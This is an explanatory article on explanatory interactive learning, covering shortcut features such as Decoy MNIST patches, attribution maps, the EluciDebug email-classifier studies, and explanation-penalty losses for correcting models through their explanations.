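# Explanatory interactive learning: correcting machine-learning models through their explanations

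## What does it mean to correct a model through its explanation?

In explanatory interactive learning, a person trains a machine-learning model by correcting its reasons as well as its answers. The model makes a prediction and displays an explanation of it, the person marks what is wrong with the explanation, and a training procedure uses those marks to change the model. The explanation might be a set of highlighted pixels or words, and the correction can be as simple as crossing some of them out. Teso and Kersting named the method in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), but the idea is about a decade older and comes from research on email software and movie reviews.

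The method is for models that give correct answers by relying on patterns that will not hold later. An artificial example shows the problem most clearly, because its designers know exactly what the model should ignore.

### A digit and a grey patch

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. MNIST is a standard dataset of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, and even a small neural network can learn to tell its ten classes apart. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built Decoy MNIST, a version designed to mislead classifiers, by adding a grey patch of 4 by 4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the digit y determines the patch's shade, which is 255 − 25y on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Every 0 therefore has a white patch, every 3 a light grey one (180) and every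 7 a dark grey one (80). In the test images, the shade is random.

On ordinary MNIST, their network classified 98% of the training images and 96% of the test images correctly. On Decoy MNIST, its accuracy was 99.6% in training but 55% in testing. It misclassified one test image of a 7 as a 3 because of the patch in the corner. How much the patches lower test accuracy depends on the network. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) trained a convolutional network, a type designed for images, on the same kind of data. Its test accuracy fell less, from 98.8% without patches to 78.9% with them.

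A feature is any property of the input that a model can use, such as the brightness of a pixel or the presence of a word. The shade of the patch is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions the model is meant for.

Labels alone cannot reveal this fault, and the reason lies in how training works. Training adjusts the network's internal weights so as to lower a training loss, a number that measures how far the predictions fall from the labels. For a classifier the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

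−Σ y log ŷ

The sum runs over all images and classes, y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the probability the network assigns to each class. Because the loss depends only on these values, a network that uses the pen strokes and one that uses the patch have the same loss if they output the same probabilities. The labels therefore provide no reason to prefer the strokes.

More labels of the same kind do not help, since each new training image also has its matching patch. Checking the model on held-back data does not help either. Ross and colleagues warn that accuracy on such data is a poor guide when they contain the same misleading feature. Testing the model on new images with random patches would expose the drop in accuracy, but somebody would first have to suspect the problem, and the drop alone would not show which feature caused it.

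Ross and colleagues also built a starker case from 5-by-5-pixel colour images. In every image of one class, the four corners share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither condition holds, so either rule sorts the images perfectly. The network learned the corner rule each time they retrained it from a new random start. It is hard to call either rule a shortcut until a person decides which one is wanted, and the labels don't include that decision.

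Real datasets can contain misleading patterns that nobody put there deliberately. Ross and colleagues describe a model meant to set priorities for pneumonia patients, which learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of readmission to hospital. Asthmatic patients are in fact at greater risk, but the ones in the data had received better care. Friedrich and colleagues worked with a public collection of skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches lie beside some of the lesions. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) studied the problem in plant research in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. They call it "Clever Hans" behaviour, after the horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioner's posture.

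### How a model's reasons become visible

To correct a model's reason for a prediction, a person must first be able to inspect it. Most work in this field uses an attribution map, an explanation that scores each part of an input by its influence on the prediction. For the misclassified 7, a map drawn over the image in colour highlights the corner containing the patch. Three techniques for computing such maps are common.

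Input gradients are the simplest method. The gradient for each pixel is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that pixel's value, ∂ŷ/∂x, which measures how much the predicted probability would change if the pixel became slightly brighter or darker. This gives one number per pixel, and large numbers mark the pixels that matter. The method needs a differentiable model, such as a neural network. Its weakness is that when the network is very sure of its answer, small changes to any pixel make little difference, so the gradients can shrink towards zero everywhere.

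LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, treats the model as a sealed box. It divides the input into pieces a person can recognise, such as words or blobs of neighbouring pixels, makes many altered copies with some of the pieces removed, and records what the model predicts for each copy. It then fits a simple linear model g to those predictions, choosing the g that minimises

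Σ π(x, x′) · (f(x′) − g(x′))²

where f is the original model, x the input in question, x′ an altered copy, and π a weight that is larger for copies closer to x. Only a handful of pieces may have a non-zero coefficient in g. Those pieces are the explanation, and the sign of each coefficient shows whether the piece speaks for or against the predicted class. LIME works on any classifier. Its weakness is the random sampling: *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty in the procedure, and Teso and Kersting, who found that the same prediction could yield different explanations, ran it ten times and kept the pieces that came up most often.

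*Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a way to show which regions of an image count towards a convolutional network's score for a class, say "dog". The network passes small filters over the image, layer after layer, and each filter produces a grid showing where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the "dog" score with respect to the grids in the last convolutional layer, then uses the gradients as weights to sum the grids into a heatmap. These grids are much coarser than the image, so the heatmap has to be enlarged, and its edges are blurry.

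The choice among the three affects what a user sees. Ross and colleagues added measurements of iris flowers to records of breast tumours so that the flower measurements revealed the diagnosis. Their network's average accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, which shows that it had been using them. Input gradients revealed this reliance, but LIME identified only one important feature, which came from the tumour records. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that a table of continuous numbers may be an unusually bad case for LIME, which works best with a few meaningful chunks that it can switch on and off.

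The speed of the explanation method also matters, because some ways of correcting a model require a new explanation for every training example at every step. In a rough laptop timing that Ross and colleagues offer only as an indication of scale, LIME took 1.54 seconds per Decoy MNIST image and input gradients took 0.000045 seconds.

### The loop and its three cases

Friedrich and colleagues describe explanatory interactive learning as a cycle of four steps, which the patched digits illustrate.

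1. **Select.** The procedure picks an input to show to the user. It can pick at random, by a rule such as "the image the model is least sure about", or let the user choose.
2. **Explain.** The model predicts a class, here 7, and an attribution map shows which pixels the prediction rests on.
3. **Obtain.** The user checks both. If the map highlights the corner, the user marks those pixels as irrelevant. The computer stores the marks as a mask, a grid of 784 zeros and ones in which the sixteen ones cover the patch.
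4. **Revise.** The training procedure updates the model, for example by adding a penalty to the loss when the explanation highlights masked pixels, or by adding copies of the image with the patch scrambled.

The cycle then starts again with another input and continues until the user is satisfied or the budget for questions runs out.

The user's task in the third step depends on whether the prediction and the explanation are correct. Teso and Kersting (2019) distinguish three cases in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*. When both are correct, the model is right for the right reasons and the user does nothing. When the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the correct label. When the prediction is correct but the explanation is not, the model is right for the wrong reasons and the user corrects the explanation. In their experiments, this correction is a list of the components that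 the explanation identifies as relevant but the user considers irrelevant.

They simplify the handling of wrong predictions by assuming that the explanation behind a wrong prediction must also be wrong, and they do not ask the user to correct it. But a network can base its answer entirely on the strokes of a smudged 7 and still call it a 1, in which case the explanation contains nothing for the user to mark as irrelevant. In other cases, correcting the explanation is more useful than correcting the label. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that mistakes a husky for a wolf because there is snow in the picture, as there was in the training photographs of wolves. The user gives the right label and also marks the snow as irrelevant.

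For Ross and colleagues, a model is right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem. These conditions usually go together, but a model can meet one without the other, for instance when the expert is mistaken. A user who marks a pixel as irrelevant is stating a belief about the problem, and the loop passes that belief to the model whether or not it is true.

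The third case distinguishes this loop from active learning, the older method on which Teso and Kersting built it. Active learning reduces the number of examples people need to label. The learner starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. In each round, it selects the example expected to improve the model most, often one the model classifies with low confidence, and a person labels it. The person sees an image and supplies a digit, but doesn't see the model's guess or the reasons for it. A variant called coactive learning shows the guess and lets the person correct it, but doesn't give a reason for the guess.

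As Friedrich and colleagues point out, a label can correct a model only where its prediction was wrong. Ross and colleagues' network classified 99.6% of the training images in Decoy MNIST correctly, so nearly all the labels a person could give would only confirm its output. Asking for labels on the images the network is uncertain about would turn up more errors, but in the training pool those labels agree with the patches too, so a person could label the whole pool correctly without correcting the fault.

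Early in training, a model has learned very little, and its explanations can be arbitrarily bad. Teso and Kersting note that these early explanations give the user plenty to correct but may also draw attention to the wrong parts of the input. They suggest showing no explanations in the first rounds.

Published experiments seldom run the whole loop with a person in it. Ross and colleagues supplied their masks before training began. Teso and Kersting tested their corrections with a simulated user, a program that is given the irrelevant components in advance and marks all of them correctly. Friedrich and colleagues generated their masks from the known positions of the patches. These tests can show whether a training procedure makes good use of perfect corrections, but not whether real people would notice the patches and mark them accurately.

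### Two lines of descent

The idea draws on two lines of research, both of which produced papers in 2007. One studies how ordinary users deal with software that learns. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, gave 13 students without a computer-science background printed emails, each with an explanation of why a program had filed it in a particular folder. The students readily went beyond saying "right" or "wrong" and proposed different weights for words, new features and combinations of features. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010), in *Explanatory Debugging*, turned this into a programme of research, and Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built a working prototype, EluciDebug. The other line tries to get more out of each hour of labelling. Zaidan,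 Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had annotators highlight the phrases that made a movie review positive or negative, and accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Those annotators explained their own judgement and never saw what the classifier was relying on. In 2017 Ross and colleagues connected this second line to the model's own explanations, for any differentiable model, but still without a user who responds to those explanations. A year later Teso and Kersting drew on both lines. They observed that the work on end users had kept to simple models such as naive Bayes, which weighs the evidence word by word, and they designed their loop to accept any classifier and any technique for explaining single predictions.

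## How did explanatory debugging let ordinary users repair a text classifier?

Explanatory debugging treats a classifier that makes mistakes as a program with a bug, and its user as the person best placed to fix it. Kulesza and colleagues, who set out the method's principles in 2015, illustrate it with an engineer called Alice. She wants mail from her colleague Bob to go into a sports folder if it mentions hockey, a project folder if it concerns their work, and a folder for Bob otherwise. An ordinary mail program lets her move a misfiled message, but does not record whether she moved it because of the topic or the sender. The hockey season may end before she has moved enough messages for the program to learn the difference. With explanatory debugging, she can see which words the program used to classify a message, and add, remove or reweight them. Teso and colleagues call it the first framework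 to make explicit use of explanations in interactive learning.

### What thirteen students wanted to change

The method grew out of the 2007 study with printed emails. *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009) describes that study in more detail and reports two follow-up experiments. The 122 messages came from an employee of the energy company Enron, who had sorted them into four folders: Personal, Resumé, Bankrupt and Enron News. The 13 students each spent 15 minutes on each of three kinds of explanation. One showed the if-then rule the classifier had used to choose the folder. Another listed up to five words that counted most for the folder and up to five that counted most against it. The third showed a similar message from the training data whose removal would have lowered the folder's score the most.

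Nine students found the rules easiest to understand, three chose the keywords and one chose the similar messages. Stumpf and colleagues also asked them to file a new message as the program would. Nearly everyone managed this after seeing rules or keywords, but only four did after seeing similar messages. The students also had trouble with the words that counted against a folder, and none of them said anything good about those words.

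The students made 331 suggestions. Just over half (53%) were about adding or removing words, and another 12% were about how much a word should count. Others could not be expressed as a list of words, such as recognising web addresses, reading a first and last name as a unit, or filing a reply with the message it answered. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that the two learning algorithms they had used could accommodate a little over half of the suggestions.

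Whether the suggestions helped depended heavily on how the algorithm used them. In the first follow-up experiment, Stumpf and colleagues turned the suggestions into constraints on a naive Bayes classifier. They deleted any word a student had rejected and forced any word a student had stressed to count in favour of the chosen folder. On 371 new messages, the classifier was on average about 5 percentage points less accurate with keyword feedback than when it learned only from the students' corrected folders. Students had often named words the classifier already relied on, such as "enron", and some constraints pushed its other settings away from better values.

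The second follow-up used the same suggestions more loosely. It treated each student's chosen words as a separate classifier, which counted how many of those words a message contained. It then added the messages that this classifier and the naive Bayes classifier together assigned most clearly to a folder to the training data. With the keyword feedback, average accuracy rose from 64% to 77%. The gain was large, but the starting point was weak, since 283 of the 371 messages belonged in Personal and filing every message there would have been 76% accurate.

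These experiments applied the feedback after the students had left. In 2008 Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues tested keyword feedback in real time, on classifiers trained on little data. Accuracy improved, but the classifiers' behaviour often swung widely early on.

### The first prototypes

The next step was to put the explanation and the correction in the same place on the screen. In *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011) describe an email prototype with nine built-in questions, such as "Why will this message be filed to Personal?" The answers showed, for example, how important each word was to a folder, and users changed the classifier by editing the answers. The prototype was modeled on the Whyline, a debugging tool that lets programmers select part of a program's output and ask why it appeared.

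The 2010 prototype, AutoCoder, applied the idea to a different task, coding interview transcripts. Social scientists often label each segment of a transcript with a code, such as "seeking information". The work is slow, and most studies have too few transcripts to train a classifier well. Before building the prototype, Kulesza and colleagues gave nine students printed transcripts that a researcher had coded, with 30% of the codes changed at random, and told them that a computer had done the coding. At first, almost all the students assumed that the computer looked for single keywords. After reading explanations, seven mentioned relationships between segments and five mentioned combinations of words. They still tended to treat a probability as a fixed rule, expecting the strongest keyword to determine the code every time.

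AutoCoder began to predict codes once the user had assigned three by hand. It listed the features that had most influenced each prediction, and the user could delete any that seemed wrong. The user could also highlight words and punctuation to create new features, including combinations such as a question mark in one segment followed by "OK" in the next.

In the test, 74 people each tried two of four versions of the program. One version had only these basic tools. A second added information about the program's logic, such as how the absence of a word affected a prediction. A third instead added information about the program's output, including a pie chart of its confidence and bars comparing how often the user and the program had applied each code. The fourth had all of these features. For each person, Kulesza and colleagues compared a classifier that used the person's corrections to the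 explanations with one that learned only from the codes the person had changed.

They scored the classifiers by F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the items assigned to a class that belong there) with recall (the share of the items belonging to the class that the classifier finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Only the version with added information about output produced a significant improvement, averaging 18%, with individual results ranging from a 33% loss to a 204% gain. The version with all the added information did worse, possibly because so many displays confused people. Kulesza and colleagues leave open whether information about output is more useful than information about logic or they had designed the output displays better.

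### The principles and their reasons

Three of the 2015 principles cover what the user sees, and the other four cover what the user can do about it. Several of the reasons behind them come from *Too much, too little, or just right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), a study of how explanations shape people's understanding. A recurring term is the user's mental model, the picture of the system in a person's head that lets them predict what it will do.

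An explanation should be sound, meaning that everything in it is true of the model. Describing a neural network as if it were a short decision tree would break this principle. A false explanation gives people a worse mental model of the system, and in an earlier study by the same group, people with better mental models were better at getting a system to behave as they wanted. Participants in the 2013 study also distrusted the least sound explanations, and people pay less attention to what they distrust.

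An explanation should also be complete, including everything important that the model uses. A list of the ten strongest features out of 10,000 can be sound and still omit the one that needs correcting. Participants in the 2013 study formed the best mental models when they had the most complete explanations.

The third requirement, that an explanation should not overwhelm, conflicts with the other two. In earlier work, users given long lists of words struggled to find the ones to adjust. Kulesza and colleagues recommend tying the explanation to the message on the screen and, where possible, choosing a simpler model so that its explanation needs little simplifying.

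In explanatory debugging, corrections should be actionable, meaning that the user edits the explanation itself. People ignore explanations when they see no benefit in reading them, and separate controls would make them transfer what they had learned from one part of the screen to another. The survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) provides some independent support, citing a study in which interactive explanations improved people's understanding more than static ones but took more time.

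Corrections should be reversible because some of them will make the predictions worse. An undo button limits the damage and makes people more willing to experiment, which is also how they learn. The system should always honour a correction, because people stop correcting a system that they think has disregarded them, as a study of learning thermostats found. This is difficult when a new label contradicts an old one, or when a label and an edited word favour different categories.

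Finally, the system should show users the incremental effects of their edits. One edit may shift the classifier's confidence in fifty predictions without changing any of the predicted labels, and a user who sees no result has little reason to make a second edit. Kulesza and colleagues also expected users' mental models to improve gradually over many such exchanges.

### EluciDebug and its arithmetic

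EluciDebug, the 2015 prototype, looks like an email program. For the selected message, one panel shows a cloud of the words behind the prediction, with each word sized by how much more probable it is in one folder than in the other. Below it, a bar chart shows the number of messages in each folder. Another panel lists every word the classifier uses, with a bar for each folder. There, the user can add words, remove them or drag the bars. After each edit, green and red arrows mark the numbers that rose or fell, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder has changed. The user can undo any number of edits to the words.

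The classifier is a multinomial naive Bayes model, which computes the probability that document d belongs to class c (here, a folder):

Pr(c | d) = Pr(c) × Pr(d | c) / Pr(d)

Pr(c) is the share of the training messages that are in the folder. Pr(d) is the same for every folder, so it doesn't affect which one the classifier picks. To get Pr(d | c), the classifier multiplies together the probabilities of the words in the message, counting a word twice if it appears twice. This treats each word as independent of the others, which is why the classifier is called "naive". In the explanation, the word cloud represents Pr(d | c) and the bar chart represents Pr(c).

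The user's edits enter through the probability of a single word w in folder c:

Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and the sums run over all the words the classifier uses. p is a prior, a count of imaginary occurrences added to the real ones. It is normally 1 for every word, which prevents a word that has never appeared in a folder from reducing the whole product to zero. EluciDebug lets the user change p.

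Suppose the classifier uses 10 words, which occur 200 times in the hockey folder, and "stanley" (as in the Stanley Cup) accounts for 3 of those occurrences. With every p at 1, the probability of "stanley" is (1 + 3) / (10 + 200) = 4/210, or about 1.9%. If the user drags its bar up and raises its p to 9, the probability becomes (9 + 3) / (18 + 200) = 12/218, or about 5.5%. Every other word in the hockey folder becomes slightly less probable, because the denominator has grown from 210 to 218.

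Suppose that the baseball folder is the same size, also has 200 word occurrences, and doesn't contain "stanley". The word's probability there is 1/210. For a message in which "stanley" is the only listed word, the edit raises the odds in favour of hockey from 4:1 to 11.6:1, and the program's confidence from 80% to 92%.

If p stayed fixed, the edit would have less effect as the user labelled more messages. If the hockey folder grew tenfold, with 30 occurrences of "stanley" among 2,000, a p of 9 would give a probability of 39/2,018, compared with 31/2,010 without the edit. A correction that had nearly tripled the word's probability would now raise it by only a quarter. To preserve the effect of the user's feedback, EluciDebug recalculates p as labels arrive, keeping the ratio of p to F and the ratio of their sums constant. In the example, p for "stanley" rises to 90 and the sum of the priors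 to 180, so the probability is 120/2,180, the same as before the folder grew. The correction therefore multiplies the word's observed frequency by a fixed factor, here about 3.7. A mistaken correction also keeps its full effect until the user reverses it.

### Half an hour of hockey and baseball

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people who had taken no more than an introductory programming course. The task was to sort messages from two internet discussion groups, one about hockey and one about baseball. The classifier started with five labelled messages on each sport, and another 1,185 were unlabelled. Forty people used EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, in which they could only label messages. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the classifier's predictions as accurate as possible.

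On average, the EluciDebug group removed 7.4 of the classifier's 10 original words, added 34.5 new ones and adjusted the importance of words 18.3 times. They labelled 47 messages each, while people in the group that could only label messages labelled 182. At the end, the average F1 score was 0.85 for the EluciDebug group and 0.77 for the label-only group.

The EluciDebug group also scored 52% higher than the labellers on a test of their mental models, with 15.8 points out of 24 against 10.4. Participants read the three short messages that an imaginary classifier had learned from, then explained how it would sort twelve others. Most of the difference came from words that had no obvious connection with a topic but happened to occur in its training messages. The EluciDebug group scored 6.8 out of 8 on these words, and the labellers scored 2.8. A shortcut in a text classifier could easily be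 a word of this kind.

During the test, the EluciDebug group had a sheet listing the classifier's important words, like the panel they had used, but the labellers did not. Some of the 52% may therefore reflect the sheet rather than what people had learned. Neither group understood that the size of a folder also affects the prediction. The EluciDebug group averaged 1.8 out of 8 on that part, although the bar chart had been in front of them for half an hour.

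### When labelling did better

The ranking reversed when Kulesza and colleagues later retrained each person's classifier on all the words in the messages that person had labelled. During the session, the labellers' classifier had used only the ten most informative words, which the program chose again after every label.

| Average F1 score | Labelling only | EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Short word list, as used in the session | 0.77 | 0.85 |
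| All words in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The retraining used all the words but only the labels, and the labellers got better classifiers because they had more labels. Without their word edits, the EluciDebug group's 47 labels still gave an average of 0.87, slightly more than the 0.85 they had reached with the edits and a short list of words. For this task, the best use of the half hour was to label as many messages as possible and let an ordinary classifier use every word.

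The short list kept the explanation readable, which did not help people who never saw one. The limit turned out to hurt classifiers trained on nearly 200 labels, although going from 10 automatically chosen words to 50 had brought no improvement in advance tests. The lead of 0.85 over 0.77 therefore shows only that editing words beat labelling within a model small enough to explain.

Editing improved the classifier more per action than labelling did. Each action by an EluciDebug user raised F1 by 0.34 percentage points on average, compared with 0.16 for a labeller, and labellers were never ahead after the same number of actions, with either word list. But labelling was faster. Labellers gave about one label every ten seconds, while the EluciDebug group took roughly 108 actions of all kinds in the same half hour. The case for editing is strongest when there are few messages to label, as in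 Alice's first weeks with a new project folder. The experiment favoured labelling because it supplied over a thousand messages. The editing tools may also have distracted people from labelling that would have helped, since three EluciDebug users labelled nothing.

### A model small enough to display

Two of the principles restrict the choice of model as well as the design of the screen. The model must respond to corrections immediately and be simple enough that a sound and complete explanation does not overwhelm the user. Naive Bayes meets both conditions because each word has one probability per folder and contributes to the result separately. Each bar on the screen corresponds to a number in the formula, so dragging a bar changes that number directly, and no further training is needed to infer what the user meant.

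The simplicity also limits what a user can express. A classifier that weighs words one at a time cannot represent a first and last name as a unit, or a reply's connection to an earlier message, unless somebody builds those in as features. AutoCoder's combinations partly addressed this. The display also works only with a small vocabulary, so EluciDebug left out most of the words that made the labellers' classifiers so accurate.

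A neural network stores no single number for the importance of "stanley" or of a grey patch in the corner of an image. An attribution map shows importance computed afterwards from the combined effect of many weights, so erasing part of the map does not change the network. Kulesza and colleagues left open whether other models could support their method and what changes that would require.

Large language models later let users build a classifier by describing in ordinary words what it should do. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared this with labelling examples and writing rules. In the study, 37 non-programmers built filters for unwanted YouTube comments, with 15 minutes for each method. Prompting a language model generally produced better filters sooner, mainly because they caught more of the unwanted comments. Refining them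 was harder, and performance often stopped improving within the first five minutes. To improve the filters further, participants pasted misclassified comments into their prompts as examples, or wrote prompts that resembled lists of rules.

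## How does a user's correction change the model?

A correction to a neural network's explanation can affect the network only through training, by changing the loss or the training examples. An explanation penalty adds a term to the loss that grows when the model relies on pixels the user marked as irrelevant. Some methods instead reward the model for relying on pixels the user marked as relevant. Counterexamples change the training data but not the loss.

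### Penalising the wrong reason

Ross and colleagues train their network to minimise a loss with three terms:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The sums run over the training images n, the classes k, the pixels i and the network's weights j.

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The last term, also standard, keeps the weights θ small. Ross and colleagues gave it little influence by setting λ₂ to 0.0001.

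The middle term is the explanation penalty. Σₖ log ŷₙₖ is the sum of the log probabilities of all classes for image n, and its derivative measures how much that sum changes when pixel i becomes slightly brighter. Aₙᵢ is the user's mask, so the derivative counts only where the user has marked a pixel as irrelevant. Squaring the derivative penalizes increases and decreases equally, and λ₁ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the cross-entropy. An image without a mask adds nothing to the penalty, so the user can correct only some of the explanations.

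Ross and colleagues decided against a loss that requires large gradients on the relevant pixels. A good model often has small gradients there when an image is easy to classify, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They also left the marked pixels in the images because a person's mask may be imprecise. With a penalty, the network can still use a wrongly marked pixel if doing so improves the predictions enough.

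### A worked example with two features

A model with only two features shows how the penalty separates two explanations that the labels cannot. Let s describe the pen strokes and x the patch. Each is +1 when it points to class 1 and −1 when it points to class 0, and in the training data they always agree. A logistic model gives class 1 the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·s + w·x))

where v is the weight on the strokes and w the weight on the patch. The other class has probability 1 − p. The derivative of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to x is w(1 − p) − wp, or w(1 − 2p), and the penalty is the square of this.

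Compare a model that relies mainly on the patch with one that has the same two weights the other way round, using a training image with s = x = 1:

| | Relies on patch (v = 0.2, w = 2) | Relies on strokes (v = 2, w = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4.04 | 4.04 |
| Explanation penalty | 2.56 | 0.0256 |
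| Probability of the correct class if the patch is misleading | 0.14 | 0.86 |

Only the penalty distinguishes the two models in training, and it is a hundred times smaller for the one that will still work when the patches change. The ordinary penalty on large weights does not help, because by itself it leads to an even split, with v = w = 1.1, and that model favours neither answer when the strokes and the patch disagree.

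The factor 1 − 2p is zero at p = 0.5, so the penalty vanishes there however large w is, and an image with that probability does nothing to reduce the model's reliance on the patch. The gradient of the probability itself is instead largest at p = 0.5. With w = 2, it is 0.5 there but only 0.02 at p = 0.99. A network that has learned a shortcut gives probabilities near 0 or 1 for most of its training images, so a penalty on the probability's gradient would be weakest on most of the images that need correcting. Ross and colleagues report that the version with logarithms worked best.

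### Choosing the weight of the penalty

Developers normally choose a setting such as λ₁ by training with several values and keeping the one that gives the highest accuracy on held-back validation data. If those data contain the same shortcut, models that rely on it can still score well, so choosing by accuracy doesn't favour values that penalise it.

Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty term and the cross-entropy are roughly equal in size. In their tests, accuracy on data without the shortcut was highest in this range, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. If λ₁ is far too large, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the network does no better than random guessing. They set λ₁ to 1,000 in most experiments.

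This rule needs no clean test data, but not every later experiment has followed it. Friedrich and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and kept those that gave the highest accuracy on test images with random patches, which someone correcting a real model may not have. The chosen values for Decoy MNIST ranged from 1 for a penalty on Grad-CAM heatmaps to 1,000,000 for a penalty on a different kind of explanation, so a value that suits one method is a poor guide to the right value for another. Accuracy was least sensitive to the choice when the penalty used input gradients.

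### The first results

For their main test, Ross and colleagues masked the patch in every training image of Decoy MNIST. Test accuracy rose from 55% to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits. On the combined iris and tumour records, masking the flower measurements made the network almost equally accurate with or without them in the test data. In both cases the masks came from the known positions of the misleading features, so they were correct and complete.

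An experiment on the small colour images tested how many corrections the method needs. The network switched from the corner rule to the top-row rule when the corners were masked in about 1,000 images, 5% of the data. Fifty masked images were enough when every training batch included some of them. With intermediate numbers of masks or a weaker penalty, the network used a mixture of the two rules.

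Masks can also reduce the amount of data a network needs. When Ross and colleagues masked everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Masking only the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. The top-row rule may be harder to learn, since four corners can share a colour in 4 ways but three top-row pixels can have different colours in 24. A correction that blocks an easy shortcut can therefore lower accuracy if the network has too few examples to learn a harder rule.

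### Penalties on other explanations

The same kind of penalty works with other explanations, as long as the training procedure can compute how they depend on the weights. Schramowski and colleagues replaced the input gradients with a Grad-CAM heatmap. Their penalty multiplies the heatmap by the user's mask and squares the result. Because the heatmap is coarse, it suits corrections to whole regions better than corrections to single pixels. The Grad-CAM penalty also slows training less than the input-gradient penalty. When Friedrich and colleagues trained a network on Decoy MNIST for 50 passes through the data, training took 96 seconds with no penalty, 291 with the Grad-CAM penalty and 492 with the input-gradient penalty.

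Input gradients describe how the output changes with a pixel while the model's weights stay fixed. Because a correction is supposed to change those weights, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) proposed using influence functions in *Right for Better Reasons*. These functions, which come from statistics, estimate how a fitted model would change if one of its training examples changed slightly. The penalty multiplies each masked pixel's influence by its input gradient and squares the product, so it is large when the pixel affects both the training and the output.

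Shao and colleagues report that this method considerably shortened the time needed to correct a classifier and produced better explanations than input gradients. In Friedrich and colleagues' test, however, the same 50 passes took 1,009 seconds, longer than with any other method. Both findings can be true if the method needs fewer passes but each takes longer. It was also harder to train, and Friedrich and colleagues had to cap the penalty to keep the gradients from growing uncontrollably.

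*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses contextual decomposition, an explanation method that scores a group of features together. The user marks a group, such as the pixels of a plaster in a skin photograph. At each layer, the method splits the network's activity into a part that comes from the group and a remainder. At the output, the group's part (β) and the remainder (γ) add up to the score for a class, and β is the group's importance. The penalty is the absolute difference between β and a target, which is zero for an irrelevant group.

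Scoring groups of features lets a user correct how the model combines them. Rieger and colleagues did this with digits whose colour was a misleading signal. Because a single pixel shows colour but not shape, they set the target score for every individual pixel to zero, so that the network could use only combinations of pixels. A penalty on input gradients can't make this correction, because it would have to mark every pixel as irrelevant.

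Contextual decomposition also avoids computing how gradients change with the weights, a step that gradient penalties require and that Rieger and colleagues say more than doubles the memory needed for training. Because it calculates β as the image passes through the network, ordinary training methods can handle the penalty, and a developer can retrain only the last few layers. Rieger and colleagues describe the extra memory as small and constant, but Friedrich and colleagues found that this method needed more graphics memory than any other they tried. Memory use may therefore depend on the network and the implementation.

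Rieger and colleagues tested the contextual decomposition penalty on a real dataset of skin-lesion photographs, in which about half of the benign cases and none of the malignant ones contain a coloured patch. A program located the patches by finding areas whose colour differed from typical light skin. On test images without patches, the penalty raised the average F1 score from 0.56 to 0.61. Leaving the patched photographs out of the training data gave 0.59, so the penalty was only slightly better than a method that requires no explanations. The input-gradient penalty lowered the score to 0.46, but memory limits had prevented Rieger and colleagues from tuning it thoroughly. Another reason for caution about contextual decomposition is that Friedrich and colleagues found it raised accuracy on Decoy MNIST even when the masks marked arbitrary pixels.

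### Rewarding the right reason

Sometimes the model needs the feature that misleads it. In visual question answering, a model answers written questions about photographs, often without using the photographs. It may answer "yellow" when asked the colour of some bananas, even if the bananas in the photograph are green. The model is relying on the words of the question, but it cannot answer without them, so a user cannot fix the problem by marking them as irrelevant.

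In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) instead trained the model to rely on the parts of a photograph that people use to answer a question about it. Their human data came from an earlier study in which people saw a question and a blurred photograph, then sharpened the photograph area by area until they could answer. The resulting attention maps covered 40,554 question-image pairs, about 6% of the dataset.

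The method, HINT, first divides the photograph into regions containing objects. Each region gets a human importance score between 0 and 1:

s = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

Here E_in is the average human attention inside the region and E_out is the average outside it. The model's importance score for the region, α, comes from the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. The human and model scores are on different scales, so HINT compares only how they rank the regions. For every pair of regions that the model ranks in the opposite order from people, the loss increases by the difference between their α values. HINT also keeps the usual loss for wrong answers.

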